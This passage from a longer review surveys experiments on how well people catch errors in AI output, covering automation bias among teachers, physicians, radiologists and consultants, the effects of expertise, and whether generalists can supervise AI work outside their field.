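How badly people cope with a failure also depends on how much of the job they handed over. An AI system for contracts might pick out unusual clauses, assess the risk in each, recommend whether to sign, or sign and send the contract on its own. Engineers say a system has a higher degree of automation when it performs later steps in this sequence or leaves the person fewer choices at any one step.

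In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. More automation clearly improved routine performance and somewhat reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and had a poorer grasp of what was going on. The harm seemed most likely where automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action.

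There is a fairly simple reason why that boundary might matter. Somebody who has to choose an action needs to keep an up-to-date picture of the situation, and builds one by doing the job. Somebody who only approves a choice can get by without the picture until the choice is wrong, and then has to assemble it from scratch under pressure. (They may also be out of practice, as Lisanne Bainbridge warned in her 1983 paper on the ironies of automation.)

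*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) illustrates the difference with simulated combat flights. In the partly automated version, a computer located and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this version than under full automation. This result fits the general pattern, although it concerns response speed rather than missed failures.

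The trade-off is hard for the people designing the work to assess, because the routine gains arrive every day and are easy to measure, while the losses come mostly from a few failures that may not occur during a trial period.

### Teachers and an unfair grade

Most of these experiments let people get used to an aid. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether a label saying who made an error is enough to change how people treat it. They showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, already graded 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the answer's five parts were correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the grade should have been 8 and was too harsh. For others, only one part was correct, so the grade should have been 2 and was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the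 grade to a colleague or an AI system, then each teacher entered the grade they thought was right.

When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if they believed a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 points if they believed an AI system had. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%, which is their headline figure. When the original grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. That estimate is very imprecise, but a joint analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

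Either way, teachers' attachment to an existing grade seems to have caused more error than their belief that a machine had given it. The original grade was three points off and the list made the right one easy to work out, yet teachers' final grades were still well over a point off even when they thought the error was a colleague's. In the lenient case, the average distance from the right grade was about 1.9 points. *Do as AI say* (2021) found much the same among physicians, who often failed to reject inaccurate advice whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a person.

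The AI label's effect on harsh grades looks real enough, but its cause is still unclear. Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, attributes it to greater trust in AI, but the teachers' own ratings contradict this. They rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both the harsh and the lenient case. The gap was smaller when the grade was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that people read severity as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, they attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability, reasoning that the AI label raised it, which is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

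The stakes were also low. Each teacher made one decision about an invented student, in a survey that typically took seven minutes. The experiment provides little evidence about complacency, which takes time to develop, but it shows that people can leave an error partly uncorrected even when finding it takes almost no work.

### Physicians and a failing aid

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an AI aid becomes less accurate during use. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had scripted its advice to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next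 ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

In the first block, participants with AI advice classified 81% of recordings correctly. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so they were rejecting too much good advice. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. They resisted much of the bad advice, since following all of it would have given them a score of zero. But they still accepted too much of it, and from the second block on they did worse than participants without AI advice.

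Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

The experiment also tested a popular safeguard. Half the participants had to commit to their own classification before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. The others saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. Judging first made no difference overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to protect people from bad advice. In the last block, the people who judged first did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the size of that gap may owe a lot to chance, so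 it would be rash to conclude that judging first is harmful.

This result is hard to explain by lack of attention or effort alone. People who judged first had listened to the recording and reached an answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. Yet in the last block, every change they made towards the AI's answer replaced a right classification with a wrong one.

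A little arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time when working alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the physician should expect the AI to be right in 89% of their disagreements, so deferring to it is sensible. As the AI gets worse, disagreements become more common, rising from an average of about three in the first ten recordings to seven or eight in the last ten. A physician who keeps count might suspect the system, but one who takes each disagreement as a sign of their own mistake will only lose confidence in their ability to interpret heart sounds.

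The confidence ratings roughly fit this explanation. People who judged first lost confidence in their unaided answers, even though those answers were as good as before, and they lost it sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question themselves when they should have questioned the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

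Real malfunctions are rarely as sudden or complete as the one in this experiment. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was broken, so it is hard to say what caused the results there. Physicians at a bedside have other information about the patient, but they also have other patients to care for.

### Is it rational to check less?

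Neville Moray, who had studied plant operators with John Lee, later objected that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. He argued that before accusing an operator of checking too little, researchers should work out how often an ideal operator would check. Even an ideal operator would sometimes miss things, because nobody can watch everything.

The basic calculation is easy. A check is worth its cost when

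$$p \times q \times L > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the output is wrong, $q$ the probability that the check reveals the error, $L$ the loss if the error gets through, and $C$ the cost of checking. Suppose that a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that each missed error costs 20 hours of repair work. Checking pays if more than about 1% of outputs are wrong. If the system improves until only 0.5% are wrong, a reviewer who stops checking saves time overall, and it would be unfair to call that reviewer careless because an error eventually got through.

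This defence works for Skitka's students up to a point. Compared with students who had no aid, those with one got about 11 more events right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed, so they came out ahead. But that count treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake when it works, the students would have been better off without it. In aviation or medicine, that ratio is easy to exceed. The students with the aid could also have improved on both groups' results by following it and glancing at the gauges when it gave an instruction.

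Other results fit the defence less well. The teachers could check with almost no effort and still left much of the error in place, though they also had little to lose. The people who judged heart sounds first had already done the work of checking, so saving effort cannot explain why they dropped correct answers. Deferring to an AI with a stated accuracy of 96% was reasonable at first, but became less so as the disagreements accumulated. The 1993 flight simulation is harder to interpret. People caught more failures when reliability varied, and a rational monitor should check an unpredictable system more often. But a rational monitor should also check a consistently poor system often.

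Moray's objection also assumes that the person deciding whether to check bears the loss from a missed error. Checking takes the clinician's time, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a miss. A reviewer with a daily quota can therefore use their own time rationally and still check far less than the patient or the hospital would want.

A reviewer usually learns $p$, how often a system is wrong, by checking its outputs, so a reviewer who checks less also learns less about whether the system has changed. For example, a reviewer might check one output in twenty because only 1% are wrong. If a software update raises the error rate to 10% and each check still catches 80% of errors, an average of 250 outputs will go by, about 25 of them wrong, before the reviewer catches an error. A reviewer who checked every output would catch one after about a dozen on average. The right amount of checking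 is therefore higher than the simple formula implies, because each check also helps the reviewer decide how far to rely on later outputs.

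## How much does knowing the subject help a reviewer?

Experienced radiologists resist wrong AI advice better than beginners do, but the two groups differ little when the advice is right. The mammogram experiment mentioned above, from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), also included moderately experienced readers. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they rated only 24.8% of images correctly, scarcely better than the inexperienced readers, so only the very experienced readers stood out. The very experienced group had just five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to a press release from the publisher, RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

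A hospital that compared these readers on routine work could easily underestimate how much experience helps. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, the very experienced readers beat the inexperienced ones by almost 10 percentage points overall. If only 1% were wrong and everybody behaved as before, the gap would shrink to less than 3 points. The very experienced readers weren't noticeably more likely to reject correct suggestions, which every group did in roughly one case in five. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the exact figures to practice, because the AI was simulated.

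Two other imaging studies found that experience protected readers more. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents invented breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Misleading estimates cut early-stage residents' accuracy in recommending the next step from 77.3% to 45.3%, but advanced residents' accuracy barely changed (90.7% to 89.3%). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, in some of which the AI had marked something harmless. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way.

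The residents' task was easier in one respect than that of a radiologist reading a real mammogram, who has to see the finding first. The residents' cases described the findings in words, and the misleading estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones, so anyone who knew what such findings usually mean could see the conflict.

### A model that predicted its own inputs

The radiologists in these experiments judge one suggestion at a time, but someone who works with an AI agent has to judge a whole piece of work, including choices the agent made without being asked. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do this, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. All used the same agent for 30 minutes on an assignment from the company's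 hiring process, which job applicants get several days to complete, and thought aloud as they worked.

The assignment was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to invent a substitute label. Without guidance, the agent did this in a circular way. For example, it might label everyone who works long evenings and attends few meetings as a "leaver", then train a model to predict that label from evening hours and meetings. The model will be right more than 90% of the time, but only because it has learned the rule that produced the labels. This error, which data scientists call label leakage, produces what looks like a finished analysis with an excellent score but contains no information about who really leaves.

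Ma and colleagues used a survey to divide the participants into eight experts and 12 novices in data science. They graded each analysis for completeness and for validity, which included choosing a sensible stand-in label and avoiding leakage. They also assessed whether participants understood their own work: which model they had built, which inputs it used, whether the data had a real label, what stood in for the missing label, and whether there was leakage.

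| | Experts | Novices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran the full analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain the model's inputs | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Built a model with leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The novices scored 14.6% higher for completeness on average, while the experts understood more of what they had produced. But 11 of the 15 models had the leakage, and none of the 11 people who made them noticed. The leakage affected 67% of the experts' models and 78% of the novices', a difference of less than one person. Only two participants, both professional data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the flaw. Two novices also produced models without it, apparently unaware that it was a danger.

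The experts' understanding scores varied widely. Some had the highest scores of anyone, but three of the eight scored zero. No novice scored above 60%. The experts with low scores had left nearly everything to the agent. One handed the task to three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. He said he normally worked this way: "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." Three experts and five novices couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, although the answer was in the instructions.

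People who were more involved in the work tended to understand it better but complete less of it. Two researchers rated each session on a five-point scale from fully autonomous agent to full human involvement, and these ratings correlated with understanding at 0.73 and with completeness at −0.59. One data scientist understood everything but finished only an eighth of the assignment, while two designers handed in complete analyses and scored zero on understanding. The 30-minute limit presumably made this trade-off harsher than it would be over several days.

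Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work wasn't measurably more complete or valid.

The participants then spent half an hour reviewing a plan and a finished analysis on another question, about which employees were adopting an AI assistant. They knew that an AI agent had written both documents but could not use AI themselves. The researchers had planted eight defects.

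| Planted defect | Noticed by (of 20) |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves out employees who never used the assistant | 14 |
| Measures adoption in only one way | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| Presents correlations to managers as a bar chart | 8 |
| Treats an arbitrary size of correlation as proof | 5 |
| Chart axis makes near-zero values look very different | 3 |
| Code does not do what the text claims | 0 |
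| Text never mentions that the analysis found no relationship | 0 |

A reader could find the first five by thinking about what the documents proposed. The last three required comparing a statement with the code or numbers behind it, and hardly anybody did that. The correlations were about −0.005, which is practically zero, yet the text beside them explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean. Recognising this takes an introductory statistics course at most, so a lack of expertise can't explain why all 20 people, including the data scientists, missed it.

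These findings come from 20 people at one company doing one task with one agent, and Ma and colleagues describe them as hypotheses for larger studies. Participants also rated their own expertise. The survey counted years of experience, confidence, and how often people used AI for data science, so a confident, frequent user of AI would score as more expert. Three of the eight "experts" did not work as data scientists. The validity scores depend on human graders checking an AI grader's preliminary marks, and the AI grader sometimes missed the leakage too.

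### Experts in teaching, but not in biology

The data-science participants had to find flaws in work they had directed themselves. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people who only had to check an AI's work. Twelve raters with teaching experience scored 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science for qualities such as accuracy, pacing and use of examples. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong, but the raters didn't know that the researchers had replaced some of its scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale.

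The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the sound ones. (These are the rates of the example reviewer in the first section, whose $d'$ was 1.13.) They caught bigger errors more often, flagging 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The raters were experienced teachers, and they missed more than half of the planted errors even though Dong and colleagues had kept only errors that a rater could verify from the video itself, without knowing physics or biology.

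Raters changed only 21% of their scores where the AI's score was planted and 17% where it was sound. Rejecting a planted score is right if the rater's own score was reasonable, so the low rate of revision is not a problem by itself. But raters seem to have changed their minds about as often whether the AI was right or wrong, much like the participants who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues. The raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's unaltered scores, but it is hard to know how much of that was practice because no group rated the videos twice without seeing the AI.

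Teaching experience was not enough to catch an error in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of the division, but it happens before the division starts. The AI system flagged this. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The raters were specialists in teaching but laypeople in biology, and a single "accuracy" rating did not show this.

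### When experts reject good advice

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct output. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment platform judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Everyone had just studied guidelines under which effective praise is specific and credits effort over talent. The AI's verdict was right 80% of the time. The figures below are for the version in which people saw only that verdict, without an explanation.

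| | Tutors | Novices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right answers with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Rejected right advice | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The tutors were better at resisting wrong advice and still had fewer right answers. This follows from how often the AI was right. If $a$ is the share of cases in which the advice is right, $u$ the share of right advice that a person rejects, and $o$ the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

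$$\text{accuracy} = a\,(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o).$$

Out of 100 cases, the AI is right in 80 and wrong in 20. The novices reject the AI's verdicts less often than the tutors do, which gains them 5.8 right answers among the 80 and loses them 1.9 among the 20, for a net lead of about four. That lead was not statistically significant in this version of the task, but the novices' lead across all versions was. If both groups kept behaving in the same way, the tutors would do better once the AI was right less than 57% of the time. Even with the AI right 80% of the time, the tutors would be the better reviewers if accepting a wrong verdict did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

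The tutors and novices were about equally bad at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Calculated from the group averages, $d'$, the signal detection measure of this ability, is 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the novices. The tutors caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, because they needed less evidence to reject a verdict. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have scored 80%.

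These tutors were not experts in a strong sense. Their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better than the novices. The experiment is a weak test of deep knowledge, but it may be informative about people who think of themselves as knowing a field. Chen and colleagues suggest that scepticism and self-confidence might explain the tutors' behaviour, though they measured neither.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured how skilled people believed they were. Their participants made personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with an AI adviser whose recommendations were always sound. Among those who received advice on every decision, people who rated their own financial skills highly switched to the recommended option 38% of the time, and everyone else switched 73% of the time. Keeping their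 first choice wasn't always a mistake, because each problem had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended the one they hadn't chosen. But after the researchers adjusted for whether the first choice was already good, among other things, the odds that a self-rated expert would switch were still only about a third of everyone else's.

Mental effort may be a cause as well as confidence, since reviewers have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. Self-rated experts became less receptive over repeated decisions. When the AI made no recommendation on some decisions, they accepted 53% of its later recommendations, a rise that Wolczynski and colleagues attribute partly to the lighter mental burden. They also cite earlier research in which professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

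*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied nine teams of experienced trivia players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then made a final choice. A team's skill at trivia did not predict how well it used the AI. Strong teams tended to stick with wrong answers, weak teams tended to abandon right ones, and middling teams balanced the two risks best. Nine teams are too few to support a general rule, and both kinds of mistake were rare. Teams passed up a right AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first guesses. The problems were concentrated in cases where one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. In those cases, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

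Knowledge may cause some false alarms, since a person who knows more rules has more to object to. In *Don't overthink it*, a study without any AI, people looked for errors in diagrams of business processes. When experts gave a wrong diagnosis, they were more likely than novices to report that a correctly used symbol was misused.

These studies only partly support the familiar view that novices accept too much advice and experts reject too much. Novices seem to accept more wrong advice in nearly all of them. Over-rejection by experts is clearest where people felt expert or were used to relying on their own answers, and it didn't appear among the senior radiologists. Rejecting advice is also sensible for someone who is better than the AI. A specialist who is right 95% of the time gains little from an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and would be wrong far more often by copying it. In *Performance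 of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. That could mean that the specialists ignored good advice, or that the advice added nothing they didn't already know.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Ma and colleagues conclude that expertise seems necessary but not sufficient for understanding AI-assisted work. The zero scores of three experts suggest a slightly different reading, that expertise matters only when people use it. An organisation should find specialists if its reviewers mostly lack knowledge, but if they mostly fail to apply what they know, specialists with the same habits and deadlines will miss much the same errors.

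Some people clearly lacked the knowledge they needed. No novice recognised the leakage in their own model, and nobody who watched the meiosis video blind caught the mistake. Diligence did not make up for this. One designer kept reading the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues." Another spent the whole session asking the agent thoughtful questions, built nothing, and afterwards could not recall what they had learned about the method.

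In other cases, reviewers had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. In the best-known demonstration, which does not involve AI, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", though they know it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the original experiments, in which people fell for 52% of such questions despite knowing the correct facts and being warned that some questions might be faulty. When the wrong name came at the start of a statement they had to judge true or false, they still missed it 26.5% of the time. The unreported null result in the adoption analysis looks like the same general kind of failure, as do many of the planted video scores.

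The two readings fit together if catching an error takes two steps:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{examine}) \times P(\text{recognise} \mid \text{examine}).$$

To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the part of the output that contains it and recognise it as an error. Subject knowledge mainly improves the chance of recognising it. For example, a specialist who examined the relevant part 20% of the time and recognised 90% of the errors there would catch 18% of errors. A novice who examined it 80% of the time and recognised 30% would catch 24%. If the specialist checked as thoroughly as the novice, the specialist would catch 72%, while the novice could not catch more than 30% even by examining everything.

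The weak step depends on the error. Novices could have studied the leaking model at length without seeing the problem, whereas almost anyone who compared the code with the text could have seen that they disagreed. Saying that subject knowledge is necessary is therefore too strong as a general rule. Even early-stage residents recommended the right step in 45% of the cases with misleading estimates, and the novices who judged praise rejected about a quarter of the wrong verdicts. The claim is about right, though, for errors that only a knowledgeable person could recognise.

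It is harder to estimate how much specialists would gain from checking more. In the data-science sessions, the people who examined the agent's work most critically were all experts, so the benefit of knowledge is hard to separate from the benefit of checking. Researchers would need to randomly assign both experts and novices to either a fixed checking routine or their usual way of working, which none of these studies did.

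## Can people with broad knowledge supervise work outside their field?

An organisation that uses AI for many kinds of work can rarely have a specialist check every output, so managers, consultants and others who know something about many fields do much of the checking. How well they do it may depend on knowledge distance (how far their expertise is from the task) and on breadth (how many fields they know something about). These are easy to confuse, but a software developer who reviews a marketing article is far from their own field and may not have broad knowledge. Most experiments compare insiders with outsiders and don't measure breadth, so there is less evidence about generalists than there seems to be.

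### The case for generalists

Some flaws in AI output don't belong to any single field. Suppose an AI system drafts a plan to shorten a clinic's waiting times by texting patients appointment reminders. A programmer may find the code sound and a lawyer may find the messages lawful, but it may take somebody who knows a little about how clinics run to ask whether missed appointments cause the waits. When Ma and colleagues had people review an AI-written analysis, the defect that most of them noticed was of this kind. The analysis examined who was adopting a tool but left out everyone who had never used it.

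Other errors involve more than one field. A contract can be legally sound and still promise deliveries that the factory cannot make, and a lawyer and an engineer who each read only their own part could both miss the problem.

Outsiders may also be less attached to a field's usual methods. In 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online for outside scientists to solve. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. This is good evidence that outsiders can contribute ideas, but the solvers chose problems they thought they could solve, and the companies that posted the problems decided which solutions worked. A generalist overseer would have to make that decision as an outsider.

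Some checking habits seem to be useful beyond the area in which a person learned them. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, separates knowledge of a particular area, such as its definitions and standard proofs, from practices that mathematicians use in every area, such as working out which assumption a proof really needs and testing a definition against examples. In one study that Glickenstein cites, university mathematicians reading unfamiliar material monitored their own understanding and made up examples more often than students did. But these habits apply across mathematics, and a mathematician may have nothing comparable for checking a treatment plan. In another study that Glickenstein cites, people without subject knowledge who helped to improve a chatbot could match experts at some simple classification. Experts contributed more to work that required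 judgement about the field, such as inventing new categories of request.

A generalist can also make up for missing knowledge by knowing whom to ask. Suppose a generalist recognises 30% of errors unaided, and refers some of the remaining outputs to a specialist who catches 80% of the errors in them. Together they catch

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times s \times 0.80,$$

where $s$ is the share of the unrecognised errors that the generalist refers. If $s$ is 50%, they catch 58% of all errors, nearly twice what the generalist catches alone. If $s$ is 10%, they catch only 36%. Picking half of the remaining outputs at random would also give 58%, so the generalist's sense of when to ask adds something only if it finds errors more often than chance would.

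### The case against generalists

People ask for help only if they suspect they need it, and an outsider has little reason to suspect a plausible error. The blog post *Domain Experts Dominate AI* (2026) describes a typical case. A programmer used an AI coding tool to build a system for handling FIX messages, the standard format in which financial firms send each other orders. The tool produced thousands of lines of well-organised code and tens of thousands of lines of tests. But the system accepted only messages that followed the standard exactly, so it couldn't handle the custom fields and dialects that firms use in practice. The programmer had never run such a system with real trading partners and didn't know anything was wrong.

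This is one practitioner's story, told in defence of specialists, but it shows why diligence may not be enough. Checking the code against the published standard would have made it look better, because the code followed the standard exactly. A reviewer would have needed to know what firms do in practice.

Generalists often judge unfamiliar work by whether it is clearly organised, uses the right terms and is coherent. These signs were imperfect but useful when a person had to understand a subject fairly well to write fluently about it. Language models produce fluent text whether or not the content is right, so a generalist who relies on these signs will accept a lot of bad work.

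People may also fail to notice when they have left their own field. Yang and Ma (2026) argue in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* that the risk is greatest in neighbouring fields, where a professional knows the vocabulary and feels entitled to an opinion but cannot reliably judge the reasoning. This claim is plausible, but their experiment had no human reviewers. It tested whether language models would adjust their warnings to a user's stated expertise. The claim also fits poorly with the best-known experiment on knowledge distance, in which people from the neighbouring field did well.

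### Writing outside one's field at IG Group

In that experiment, described at the start, Vendraminelli and colleagues had marketing and technology specialists try the web analysts' job of writing articles. The 78 participants worked for IG Group, a British online trading company. The technology specialists were software developers and data scientists. Everyone first outlined an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers gave a generative AI tool to a random selection of participants. Graders scored the results from 1 to 5.

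| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 12 | 26 | 40 |
| Outline without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | about 3.4 |

The outlining scores come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), which reports that technologists averaged 3.38 on the article with AI and 3.42 without it. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) instead reports 3.42 as the score with AI. By either figure, technologists who used AI scored about half a point below the other two groups. They may still have saved a lot of time, because AI cut the average time for writing an article from 87 minutes to 22 across all participants.

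All three groups scored just over 4 when outlining with AI, but this is weaker evidence about their judgement than it seems. Outsiders may be good at judging outlines, or the tool's outlines may have been good enough that anyone who accepted them would do well. To tell which, researchers would need to plant some bad outlines and see who noticed.

The writing task is more informative because participants described in interviews what they had done with the AI's text. According to Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, a column co-written by one of the researchers, technologists often made the text worse. They cut "marketing spin", shortened articles below the best length for search engines, and removed calls to action (lines that urge readers to do something next). One data scientist explained that he preferred articles that are "clear and direct". If he had been reviewing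 the text, his objections would have been false alarms, because he was applying the standards of technical documentation to marketing and rejecting material that marketers wanted. Many others pasted in the AI's suggestions because they couldn't tell how to adjust them, according to Harvard Business Review.

The experiment bears on supervision only indirectly, because an article's score depends on how well somebody prompts and writes as well as on how well they judge. A reviewer can also send a draft back or show it to a web analyst. Whether an article needs a call to action is a professional convention that an outsider can't learn from the article itself. It would be wrong to expect the same gap when a reviewer only has to compare a figure with its source. The result probably applies best to work whose quality depends on unwritten conventions, which includes much professional work.

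The groups were also small, particularly the 12 web analysts, only some of whom used AI. The technologists were specialists from a distant field, not generalists, so the experiment tests the effect of that distance and provides almost no evidence about breadth. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the publication Charter that domain knowledge will remain vital but that people may need to specialise less within a domain. For example, a company might employ marketers with broad skills in place of people who do only search-engine optimisation. That fits the marketing specialists' scores, but it is a much more modest claim than saying a good generalist can supervise anything.

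### Why uneven ability is hard to map

A reviewer who can't judge an output might still learn which kinds of task the AI handles well. A 2023 experiment showed how hard this can be, even on familiar tasks. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half worked on a business case much like those in the firm's job interviews, in which they had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The correct answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4, then the leading model, got it wrong when given the instructions and the documents.

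Without AI, 84.5% of consultants gave the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. On a separate set of 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers. The paper calls the boundary between tasks that suit AI and tasks that don't a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

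Graders who did not know the right answer also rated, on a ten-point scale, how coherent and persuasive the recommendations were. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored around 7, about 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it. Right recommendations written without AI averaged about 6. The comparison is rough because only about 20 consultants got the case wrong without AI. A manager who judged these recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one.

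AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard, according to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). An impressive answer is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good, even on an easier task. Managers learn to expect otherwise from supervising people, because an engineer who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same kind.

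A specialist can find where an AI is strong and where it is weak by marking a sample of its outputs and noting where the errors cluster. An outsider can't mark the sample reliably. If the outsider accepts plausible errors as correct answers, the AI seems strong in every area, and further experience only makes the outsider more confident. In the terms used earlier, the outsider's trust has low resolution, and the outsider gets no feedback to improve it.

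Later work has found some support for this worry. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked BCG consultants in 2024 to do data-science tasks, then to estimate how likely GPT-4 was to solve unrelated problems. Using ChatGPT for the tasks made consultants worse at judging its limits, and they gave it a 5 to 10 percentage point higher chance than the others did on each of four problems that it could not solve, such as finding the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. This may not have harmed their work much, since consultants who were already overconfident about ChatGPT before the experiment benefited only slightly less from using it.

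The results on the brand case are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. GPT-4 is several generations old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can bring any given task within reach. They also acknowledge that they tested only one task beyond GPT-4's ability, so the fall in correct answers does not estimate how much AI harms difficult work in general. But it is still hard to tell which tasks AI can do. The agent that Ma and colleagues tested could build a complete predictive model from a short instruction, yet it often trained that model to predict its own inputs. Better models also change which tasks AI can do, so an organisation's list from last year may be wrong in places.

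### Expert bosses and broad-minded forecasters

Managers in large organisations have long supervised specialists whose jobs they couldn't do themselves, so research on managers may be relevant. In *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), Benjamin Artz, Amanda Goodall and Andrew Oswald analysed surveys of about 35,000 workers in the United States and Britain. They found that workers were considerably more satisfied with their jobs if their boss was technically competent, for instance able to do the worker's job if necessary. Among workers who stayed in the same job, satisfaction rose when the boss's competence did.

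The surveys are decent evidence that subject knowledge makes someone a better boss in the eyes of their workers, but poor evidence about catching errors, which they did not measure. Workers mostly rated their own bosses, and a contented worker may rate a boss generously. Some likely benefits of an expert boss, such as understanding what workers need and setting reasonable targets, also come from motivating people and have no obvious counterpart when an AI system does the work.

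Goodall's 2011 study of top-ranked American hospitals found that those run by physicians had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by professional managers. But better hospitals may find it easier to attract eminent physicians as leaders. Chief executives also don't review diagnoses, so if physician leaders do improve care, they may do it by hiring well and setting priorities.

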